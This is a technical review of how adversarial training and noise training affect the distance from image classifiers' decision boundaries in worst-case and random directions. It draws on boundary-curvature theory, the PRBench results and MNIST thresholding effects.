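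Suppose someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The component of the noise along $n$ also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The network makes an error when this component is larger than $r$. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, then $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. Solving for the distance gives

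$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For example, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ gives $r = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 5.54 on CIFAR-10. A network that classifies correctly under 99% of random changes of about this length therefore still has an adversarial example at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, the typical length of the noise would be only 0.17, which is less than $r$. The number of dimensions affects the length of the noise but not the relation between $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $r$.

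The formula also implies that errors in noise must be very rare for the boundary to be far away in the worst direction. Even with noise as strong as $\sigma = 0.6$, a worst-case distance of 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$, which is too low to confirm directly with any feasible number of noisy copies.

To test the model, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including an adversarially trained one, most images were close to the line the formula predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the networks' error rates in noise.

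The formula is less reliable for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and an attack targeting that class reached it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error at only 0.024, in the region for the indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on one wrong class can therefore be about ten times the worst-case distance.

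### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how fast a set grows when one adds all the points within a given distance of it. Among all sets that random noise hits with the same probability, half-spaces grow most slowly. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the network misclassifies, and let $\mu$, the probability that a noisy copy of the image falls in $E$, be below one half. Then

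$$\operatorname{median\ distance\ from\ a\ noisy\ copy\ to\ } E \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality if $E$ is a half-space.

The right-hand side is the same as in the previous formula, but the left-hand side is the distance from a noisy copy instead of the clean image. In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image.

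Suppose that a network classifies everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything beyond that incorrectly, so that the boundary is a sphere. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ nearly always has a length close to 5.54. About 1% of noisy copies are then misclassified, and the median noisy copy is only about 0.16 from the boundary, but the clean image is 5.71 from it in every direction. Errors on noisy copies therefore imply adversarial examples near the clean image only if the boundary is close to flat.

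For five networks, Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The estimates were close to the limit set by the inequality, so a boundary of another shape with the same error rate in noise could not have put the noisy copies much farther from an error.

### Noise that finds the boundary too often

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely noise of limited length crosses a flat boundary. If the noise is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $R$ around the image, and $R$ is at least $r$, the probability of crossing is at most

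$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this probability is less than 1 in $10^{192}$ when $R$ is twice $r$, and about 1 in 10 million when $R$ is ten times $r$. Testing 2,000 samples per image at ten times $r$ would reveal an error for at most about 0.02% of images.

Real networks made errors far more often. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each image. When the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes from balls with radii of two, five and ten times the length of the attack. At least one of these changed the label for 0.17% of the test images at twice the length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times (medians over the pairs of classes they report).

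The boundary could still be flat, because the attack may have missed its nearest point. Sutton and colleagues measured the shortest successful change along the direction found by a gradient-based attack, and this length can be greater than $r$. If the true $r$ were 0.63 times that length, a flat boundary would produce the 41%. The result at five times the length is harder to explain this way, because the true $r$ would have to be about 0.4 times the measured length for the most sensitive images. A boundary that bends towards the image would also produce more errors than a flat one.

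### How curvature changes the distance

Curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bends away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a given direction reaches a positively curved boundary sooner than a flat one, and a negatively curved boundary later, if at all.

Random directions are extremely sensitive to this effect. A random ray travels almost parallel to the boundary, so after a distance $t$ it has moved sideways by nearly $t$. If the boundary wraps around the image with a radius of curvature $R$, it has come closer by about $t^2/(2R)$ at that point. The ray meets it when

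$$t\cos\theta = r - \frac{t^2}{2R}.$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 ray would meet a flat boundary at the median distance of $82r$, and $R$ is $3{,}072r$. Over a sideways distance of $82r$, a boundary with this $R$ departs from flatness by only $1.1r$, but that matters a great deal because the ray only has to gain $r$ to reach a flat boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image, the ray meets it at $49r$. If it bends away by the same amount, the ray never meets it. Even a ray parallel to the flat boundary would meet the one that bends towards the image, at $78r$.

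The same bend in the boundary barely affects the worst-case distance, because the worst direction goes straight to the nearest point on the boundary. Two networks can therefore have the same worst-case distance but very different distances in random directions.

The principal curvatures describe how the boundary bends at each point. They are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions within the surface. A random direction has a small component along each of these, so the curvature along it is roughly a weighted average of the principal curvatures, in which positive and negative values partly cancel.

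Strong positive curvature in a few directions can still bring the boundary closer in most directions. Suppose the boundary is at distance $r$ in every direction within a 50-dimensional subspace and is flat in the remaining dimensions, like the wall of a long pipe. A random ray hits the boundary when its component within the subspace reaches length $r$. On CIFAR-10 this happens at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072/50}\,r \approx 8r$, a tenth of the median distance for a flat boundary.

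Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a result of this kind for universal perturbations, which are single changes that make a network misclassify most images. They assume that the boundary has a curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions of an $m$-dimensional subspace shared by all images. With distances in units of $r$, a random direction in that subspace then changes most labels at a length of roughly

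$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The total number of dimensions $d$ does not appear in this expression, so a random direction can reach the boundary within a short distance if it is drawn from a subspace in which the boundary curves around the image.

### Which way do real boundaries bend?

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most were close to zero. A few were large, and among these the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. If the boundary kept curving this way far enough from the nearest point, most random rays would travel farther before reaching it than the flat model predicts.

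*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that the average curvature is negative near natural images and positive near adversarial examples. These results are consistent because an adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the natural image, so a boundary that bends away from the image bends around the adversarial example. This helps explain why He and colleagues found that most directions from an adversarial example led quickly back to the original class.

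The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them from 100 training images. Adversarial changes had 60% to 64% of their length in the subspace spanned by these directions, compared with 25% for random changes. Random noise confined to the subspace caused many more errors than equally strong noise perpendicular to it.

Curvature may not fully explain that difference. If 64% of the length of $n$ lies in a 200-dimensional subspace, a random direction in that subspace has a typical cosine with $n$ of $0.64/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.045$, compared with 0.014 for a random direction perpendicular to the subspace. So even a flat boundary would be about three times closer for noise inside the subspace than for noise perpendicular to it.

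*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) links the curved directions to the features networks use to recognise classes. Moving an image along a strongly curved direction changed the score of its class, while moving it along a flat one barely changed any class score over a wide range of distances. Since most directions are nearly flat, much of a random change has little effect on the prediction.

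Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in this earlier work. They tested two of the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis had an average error of about 150. Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula, which is correct only if the gradient in one of its terms has length 1. The other formula scales the gradient to length 1, and its errors on the spheres were exactly what one extra zero among the curvatures would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero would hardly matter. The objection is therefore serious only if the researchers computed the curvatures with the formula as printed, without first scaling the gradient.

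Paiton and colleagues' own method, which gave the right answer on the spheres, also supports the main findings. Near natural images, the boundaries of their ordinary networks tended to have negative average curvature, and the curvature was much smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces chosen because the boundary was close.

### The prediction for adversarial training

If the boundary is flat, the random-direction distance is $r$ times a number that depends on the dimension and the sampling method but not on how the network was trained. Adversarial training would then raise the worst-case and random-direction distances by the same factor. The whole curve of sorted distances around an image would also stretch by that factor, as long as the rays stayed within the range of valid images.

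We can test this prediction on the networks of He and colleagues. PGD training increased the average size of the smallest change they found by a factor of about 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on MNIST. If the boundaries are flat, distances in random directions should grow by the same factors.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training should increase the L2 distance to the boundary along the shortest of 1,000 random rays from about 3 to about 14. The median distance cannot increase as much as predicted. For the adversarially trained network, $r$ is 0.83, so the predicted median is $82r = 68$, but no two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart. On MNIST the predicted increase is small, but a decrease would mean that the boundaries had not stayed flat.

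## Does adversarial training move the boundary away in random directions?

The first direct measurement, by He and colleagues, used the ray search to compare an ordinary network with a PGD-trained one on each of two datasets. The PGD-trained network's boundary was farther from benign examples than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10, but closer on MNIST. They concluded that the effect of PGD training on robustness to random perturbations is "not universally beneficial nor harmful".

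### What the rays found

The flat-boundary model predicted that PGD training would multiply random-direction distances by about 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on MNIST. The distances did increase on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear whether they increased by the predicted factor, because He and colleagues published them only as plots and did not state how many images the plots cover. The MNIST result contradicts the prediction, so the boundary did not stay flat on that dataset. This is probably because the PGD-trained MNIST network had learned to threshold its pixel values.

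They also tested region classification, which takes the majority vote among random points in a small cube around the image, on the same networks. On 100 benign CIFAR-10 images, the vote lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 96% to 93% and left the PGD-trained network's at 86%. A difference of three images is weak evidence, but it agrees with the ray measurements. On MNIST the vote made no difference to either network, although the cube extended 0.3 from the image along every pixel axis. A random point in that cube is typically at an RMS distance of $0.3/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.17$ from the image. So even on the PGD-trained MNIST network, the prediction probably doesn't change within that distance in most random directions.

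The CIFAR-10 comparison has a selection problem because He et al. measured each network's distances only from images that network classified correctly. If the accuracies above are typical, this excludes about ten more images in every hundred for the PGD-trained network than for the ordinary one. Those extra images are probably hard ones, many of them close to a boundary, so excluding them makes the PGD-trained network's distances look longer. The problem hardly affects the MNIST comparison, since both networks classified at least 99% of the images correctly.

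### Noise levels and worst-case distances on the same images

Ford and colleagues measured how training affects robustness to both random and worst-case perturbations. They compared three wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had released two of them, one trained ordinarily and one trained with PGD. Ford and colleagues trained the third on images with Gaussian noise, drawing its standard deviation $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 0.4.

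On average, PGD training and noise training each raised the worst-case distance and the noise level that gives a 1% error rate. PGD training raised the worst-case distance more than noise training did, but raised the noise level less.

If the boundary were flat, the worst-case distance would be 2.33 times the noise level on every network, so training would change both by the same factor. The PGD-trained network departed from this ratio the most, with worst-case distances more than 2.33 times its noise levels. PGD training therefore moved the boundary away by a smaller factor in random directions than in the worst direction.

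The size of this departure is uncertain. The PGD search went no farther than an L2 distance of 1, so Ford and colleagues recorded any longer distance as 1, which understates the departure on the network with the longest distances. But PGD can also miss the nearest error, which would overstate the departure.

A boundary that bends towards the image would produce such a departure, but several flat boundaries could too. Suppose nine wrong classes have flat boundaries at the same distance and at right angles to one another. Each then accounts for a ninth of the 1% error rate, or 0.11%, and the distance is about 3.06 times the noise level, instead of 2.33 for a single flat boundary. Adversarial training could bring a network closer to this arrangement, because the attack repeatedly finds the nearest wrong class and the training moves that class's boundary away. The measurements do not show how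 much of the departure comes from each cause.

Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of corrupted test images with five levels of severity. They left out its Gaussian noise but reported results for its three other kinds. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The table gives the accuracy on each, averaged over the five levels.

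| Training | Speckle | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| PGD | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

PGD training improved accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points, although it used no random noise of these kinds. Training on noise helped more, as expected, since the test noise resembled the training noise. Adversarial training is therefore not the most effective way to move the boundary away in random directions.

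Noise training also has limits. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. For about 40% of test images, a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$ still misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of the image.

### A benchmark for random perturbations

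In the largest comparison, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven datasets with 13 training methods. They measured probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. They drew 100 random perturbations for each test image and recorded how often the prediction was still correct. A network's score is the average of these rates over the images it classifies correctly without noise.

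The main example is ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. PGD training used a ten-step attack with the usual budget of 8/255. Noise training used one random perturbation of each image at a time, within the same budget. The table gives the scores at a radius of 0.1, about three times that budget. Uniform noise at this radius shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

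| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.7% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 82.3% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

PGD training scored highest in every column, even against networks trained on the same kind of noise used in the test. Five other forms of adversarial training scored between 95.2% and 96.5% under uniform noise, so the result does not depend on the details of PGD training.

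Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3% for PGD training and zero for both ordinary and uniform-noise training. Uniform-noise training could have doubled the worst-case distance and still left almost every image vulnerable to AutoAttack. On the ordinary network of He and colleagues, the average smallest change had an L2 length of 0.18, while a perturbation within the L-infinity budget can have an L2 length of up to 1.74.

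Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that draws 20 random perturbations per image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting network classified 33% of images correctly under 20-step PGD but none under AutoAttack, which suggests that picking the worst of 20 random perturbations is a poor substitute for searching for the worst direction.

The three noise columns are close to being one experiment repeated at different noise strengths. Each of the four networks in the table scored within a quarter of a point under Gaussian noise with a radius of 0.08 and uniform noise with a radius of 0.1. Both kinds of noise consist of thousands of independent pixel changes, so their component along almost any fixed direction follows a bell curve, and their effect depends mainly on their overall length. The scores presumably match at different radii because Gaussian noise was longer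 than uniform noise of the same nominal radius. The agreement between the columns does confirm that the result holds for random directions in general.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how much farther away the boundary is. Under uniform noise at the training budget of 8/255, the ordinary network scored 97.6%. By interpolation, the PGD-trained network's score fell to 97.6% at a radius of about 0.084, so it tolerated noise about 2.7 times as strong. This is less than the factor of 4.6 by which PGD training lengthened the smallest change on He and colleagues' wide residual network. The networks and measures differ, but the comparison fits Ford and colleagues' finding that the worst-case distance grows more.

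At greater noise strengths, the flat model no longer fits the ordinary network. At a radius of 0.12, where uniform noise has a typical L2 length of 3.8, this network misclassified 53% of noisy copies. Noise can push an image across a single flat boundary at most half the time, so at these distances the ordinary network's boundary must bend towards many of the images, or several boundaries must surround them. The PGD-trained network misclassified only 5% at the same radius.

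### Does the robustness come for free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and offer the deliberately bold hypothesis that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Adversarial training does provide this robustness without aiming for it, so anyone already training against attacks gets it with no extra work. For someone who cares only about random noise, though, adversarial training has large drawbacks. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, PGD training took ten times as long per epoch as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

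The score does not reflect that loss of accuracy, because it leaves out every image that the network misclassifies without noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network should get no credit for keeping a wrong label when noise is added, and they quote another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. Under that rule, misclassified images would lower the average, whereas Zhang and colleagues exclude them. Their robust accuracy counts all test images, so the two measures in their tables have different denominators.

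Multiplying the score by clean accuracy puts the missing images back with a value of 0. The product is the share of all noisy copies for which the network classifies both the copy and the clean original correctly. These are the products for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise:

| Training | Radius 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
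| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At the training budget, PGD training now comes last, nine points behind ordinary training. At 0.08 it overtakes ordinary training but trails both kinds of noise training. It catches up with Gaussian-noise training only at 0.12.

The products only approximate accuracy on noisy images, because they leave out misclassified images that noise pushes into the correct region. Counting these cases could raise PGD training's score the most, because its network misclassifies the most clean images. But to close the gap with ordinary training at 8/255, the network would have to correctly classify more than half of the noisy copies of those images. That is implausible, since noise of this strength changed fewer than 1% of its correct predictions. Smaller differences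 are less reliable, because each score uses 100 random draws per image and the tables don't report variation between training runs. The 0.1-point difference at 0.12 is too small to separate the methods.

The benchmark's overfitting figures seem to include images that the network misclassifies without noise. The PGD-trained network's probabilistic robustness at 8/255 falls by 11.4 points from training images to test images, compared with 6.2 points for the ordinary network. But the PGD-trained network's test score was 99.6%, so the fall could be at most 0.4 points if the calculation left those images out.

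Counting all the images also makes these results easier to reconcile with those of Ford and colleagues, whose accuracies on CIFAR-10-C include clean errors and are higher with noise training. The strength of the training noise also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained with noise within 8/255 and tested with noise up to almost four times as strong, while Ford and colleagues trained with $\sigma$ up to 0.1 or 0.4. Stronger training noise might have kept noise training ahead at 0.12 too.

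Some forms of adversarial training lose less clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built a variant in which the attack maximizes the change in the network's output probabilities instead of the loss for the true label. This variant reached 87.6% clean accuracy, and its product at a radius of 0.12 was 82.9%, three points higher than that of Gaussian-noise training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.8%, slightly below that of PGD training. A method designed to improve probabilistic robustness by choosing among several PGD attacks had a similar product, 82.4%, but took more than five times as long to train as PGD.

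### Separating distance from accuracy

The products are the better guide for choosing a network for noisy images. They are less suitable for studying the boundary itself, because they combine its distance from benign examples with the network's accuracy on those examples. The original score measures only the distance, but it averages over different images for each network, as the plots of He and colleagues do.

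The published figures show that selection cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.9% of the clean test images correctly and the PGD-trained one 83.8%, so at least 78.7% of the images must be ones that both classified correctly. At a radius of 0.1, the ordinary network's score on these shared images is at most about 74%, even if all the noisy copies it classified correctly came from them. The PGD-trained network's score on the same images is at least 96%, even if all its errors were on copies of them. For this pair of networks, PGD training moved the boundary away from benign examples in random directions.

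The same calculation is inconclusive at 8/255 because the ordinary network makes so few errors there that all of them could be on images that the PGD-trained network misclassifies without noise.

### Other datasets and a larger network

The pattern varies widely between datasets. The next table gives the products for ordinary and PGD training at the smallest and largest radii. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds images from ImageNet. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. TinyImageNet and ImageNet-50 are subsets of ImageNet with 200 and 50 classes. All the networks are ResNet-18 except the last, which is a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, pretrained on other images.

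| Dataset and network | Ordinary, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Ordinary, 0.12 | PGD, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 58.1% | 67.9% | 1.1% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 83.5% | 44.6% | 79.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.6% | 49.8% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| SVHN | 95.5% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet-50 | 79.1% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large transformer | 97.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |

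On CINIC-10, the PGD-trained network scores higher than the ordinary one even at the smallest radius, because the ordinary network is extremely sensitive to noise. On SVHN and ImageNet-50, the ordinary network scores higher at every radius tested. These ordinary networks were already fairly robust to noise, scoring 93% and 87% at a radius of 0.12, so PGD training had less room to improve robustness, and the loss in clean accuracy outweighed the gain.

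A model can be robust to random noise without being robust to adversarial attacks. With ordinary training, the transformer kept 92% of its correct predictions under uniform noise with a radius of 0.1, and the ResNet-18 kept 62%, but both had a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack.

PGD training raised the transformer's score at this radius from 92% to 98%, but the selection of images could explain the whole difference. The ordinary transformer classified more noisy copies correctly than the total number of copies of the images that both networks must share, so it might have made no errors on those images. The same is true of SVHN and ImageNet-50. The evidence that PGD training moves the boundary away is firm for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. Ordinary training leaves those networks so sensitive to strong noise that the selection of images could not explain the difference.

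On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used a small convolutional network and much stronger noise, with radii from 0.3 to 0.45. Under uniform noise, the PGD-trained network scored higher than the ordinarily trained one at every radius, with 97.8% against 83.5% at the largest. But at that same radius, it scored about two points lower under Gaussian noise and about four points lower under Laplace noise. The reversal that He and colleagues found on MNIST therefore also occurs on another network, but only for some kinds of noise.

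## Why did adversarial training bring the boundary closer on MNIST?

He and colleagues did not explain why PGD training brought the boundary closer to benign examples on MNIST. The most likely reason is that nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. A network can use this to ignore small changes to every pixel, but it may then react more strongly to larger changes in some pixels.

### Which changes cause the errors

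Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained using PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

| Test images | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the main components of the data, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 63.3% | 47.1% |
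| Random spatial distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Pepper noise overwrites randomly chosen pixels with an extreme value. For the noise along the main components, Ford and colleagues drew Gaussian noise and kept only the part along the 100 directions in which MNIST images vary most. The spatial distortion bends the digit by shifting pixels, without adding noise. The PGD-trained network did better than the ordinary one only on this test. Under Gaussian noise, it made seven times as many errors as the ordinary one.

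Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested a wider range of changes, with 15 kinds of corruption. The ordinary network averaged 91.2% and the PGD-trained one 80.1%, but the difference varied greatly between corruptions. These are some of the results:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Canny edges (only the outlines remain) | 67.2% | 79.8% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% |
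| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Zigzag lines drawn over the image | 91.8% | 70.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% |
| Inverted vertical stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| Increased brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% |

The five largest losses all came from corruptions that brighten parts of the black background. Shot noise, which leaves black pixels black, did almost no extra harm. Changing the size of the digit does not fit this pattern, because it adds no light to the background, yet the PGD-trained network lost ten points more than the ordinary one.

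The two networks in this comparison had different architectures, which could account for some of the difference. Ford and colleagues' table may also compare different architectures, since the clean accuracies match and Gilmer worked on both papers. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) compared adversarially trained MNIST networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and also found severe drops on MNIST-C. The two MNIST networks in the paper by He and colleagues shared an architecture as well.

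### The gap between black and white

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to at least 0.7, so neither can end up between those values. A network that turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white therefore recovers the original image exactly.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves a version of this for a simplified dataset in which every value is −1 or 1. Thresholding at zero undoes any L-infinity change smaller than 1. With thresholding, a classifier learned from a single example has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability, provided the individual values carry enough information about the class. The paper also proves that robust learning takes many more examples than ordinary learning when the data are drawn from bell curves, which leave no gap between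 values.

Mądry and colleagues found that their networks had learned to threshold without being told to. They inspected two PGD-trained MNIST networks and found that each used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of these three had a single non-zero weight, so it rescaled the image instead of combining neighbouring pixels. The next operation in the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output for a pixel of value $x$ is

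$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The output stays at zero until $x$ exceeds $\beta/\alpha$.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, worked out these thresholds for one of Mądry and colleagues' networks. Two filters had a threshold of about 0.3 and the third about 0.7, which are the edges of the gap. This also fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that their network lost accuracy sharply once the attack's budget rose a little above 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports threshold filters in another MNIST network with L-infinity training, but no consistent relation between the number of such filters and how well a network performs.

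Thresholding can provide much of this robustness without adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* describes networks with a fixed pair of threshold filters as their first layer, which came close to the best known robustness on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 with ordinary training. Adding the filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take values across the whole range, leaving no gap in which to place a threshold. If thresholding causes the reversal on MNIST, this difference between the datasets would explain why He and colleagues did not see a reversal on CIFAR-10.

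In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel set to black or white. The median L-infinity distance to the nearest error they could find was 0.34, the same as for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary network trained on unmodified images. But when perturbations were limited to 0.3, the PGD-trained network had a robust accuracy of 88%, compared with 64% for the network trained on black-and-white images.

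Mądry and colleagues had less success when they manually built their robust networks' features into another network. PGD made this network misclassify every test image when it was not adversarially trained. One possible reason is that the learned filters are ramps rather than steps, so above the threshold their output still depends on the pixel's exact value. If an attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output of a ramp that starts at 0.3 falls by more than 40%, and the later layers have to learn to tolerate such changes.

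### How a threshold amplifies noise

A black $28 \times 28$ image shows why thresholding might help against PGD but not against Gaussian noise. If an attacker raises every pixel by the full budget of 0.3, the change has an L2 length of $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$, but a threshold just above 0.3 removes all of it.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ also has a typical L2 length of 8.4, but its size varies from pixel to pixel. Each pixel has about a 16% chance of rising by more than 0.3, which is one standard deviation, so about 124 of the 784 pixels do. A step function with its threshold just above 0.3 turns nearly all of them fully white, which increases the L2 length of the change to about $\sqrt{124} \approx 11$.

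The learned ramps have a milder effect because they pass on only the part of each value above the threshold. This excess averages 0.16 for the 124 pixels, compared with 0.7 for a white pixel, so the 124 pixels together have the same total output as about 28 white pixels. That is still a lot, since the average MNIST image is only about as bright in total as 100 white pixels. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker noise.

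| Noise level $\sigma$ | Black pixels raised above 0.3 | Total output of the ramp, in white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 52 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 124 | 28 |

Tripling the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore increases the ramp's output several hundredfold. Weak noise should barely affect a network with such filters, but the network should become much more sensitive once the noise is strong. This would explain why region classification did not change the accuracy of He and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network on benign images. Their random points changed each pixel by at most 0.3, so no black pixel could cross the threshold.

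It would also help explain the mixed results of Zhang and colleagues. Their PGD-trained MNIST network did better than the ordinary one under uniform noise but worse under the strongest Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.45 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.15 above the threshold, while Gaussian and Laplace noise can turn it fully white.

Thresholding is a weaker explanation for the result with noise along the main components. That noise has a typical L2 length of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$, or about 0.11 per pixel, so relatively few black pixels should cross 0.3. Yet the PGD-trained network lost 16 points more than the ordinary one.

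### What thresholding leaves unexplained

The toy calculation explains how grey noise becomes white specks, but not why PGD-trained networks are so sensitive to specks that are white to begin with. Schott and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and counted how many pixels had to change before the prediction did. The median was 44 for both the plain network and the one with black-and-white inputs, but 13.5 for the PGD-trained network. Thresholding does nothing to a pixel that is already fully white, so it is not surprising that the first two networks scored the same, and something else must have made the PGD-trained network more sensitive.

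The boundary may be closer because the PGD-trained network's first layer processes one pixel at a time. First-layer filters in networks of this kind usually cover 5 by 5 pixels, so an ordinary network's first layer can average an isolated speck with the pixels around it. In the PGD-trained network, only later layers can do this. No experiment in these papers tests this explanation.

Schott and colleagues also found no reversal under Gaussian noise. The median length of the shortest noise that changed the prediction was 5.4 for the PGD-trained network and 5.2 for the plain one. This measure depends on the draws that change the prediction at the shortest length, whereas Ford and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed noise level, so both results can be right. The size of the reversal, and perhaps its existence, therefore depends on how one measures robustness to noise.

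The evidence is therefore strong that Mądry and colleagues' networks learned thresholds and that thresholds protect against L-infinity attacks on MNIST. The idea that thresholds also cause the sensitivity to noise is inferred from which corruptions do the most harm. Applying this explanation to He and colleagues' measurements also assumes that their network learned thresholds, which is likely because they used the same architecture and budget as Mądry and colleagues. A direct test would be to add a threshold layer to an ordinary MNIST network and see whether the distances in random directions shrink.

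### Did the worst-case distance grow?

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the average L2 distance from MNIST images to the boundary was nearly twice as long with PGD training as with ordinary training. This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, who measured distances in random directions, because Mickisch and colleagues estimated the worst-case distance. Unless the boundary is flat, one can grow while the other shrinks. In He and colleagues' own MNIST networks, the smallest change they found that altered an image's classification grew by a factor of 1.2, while the boundary came closer in random directions.

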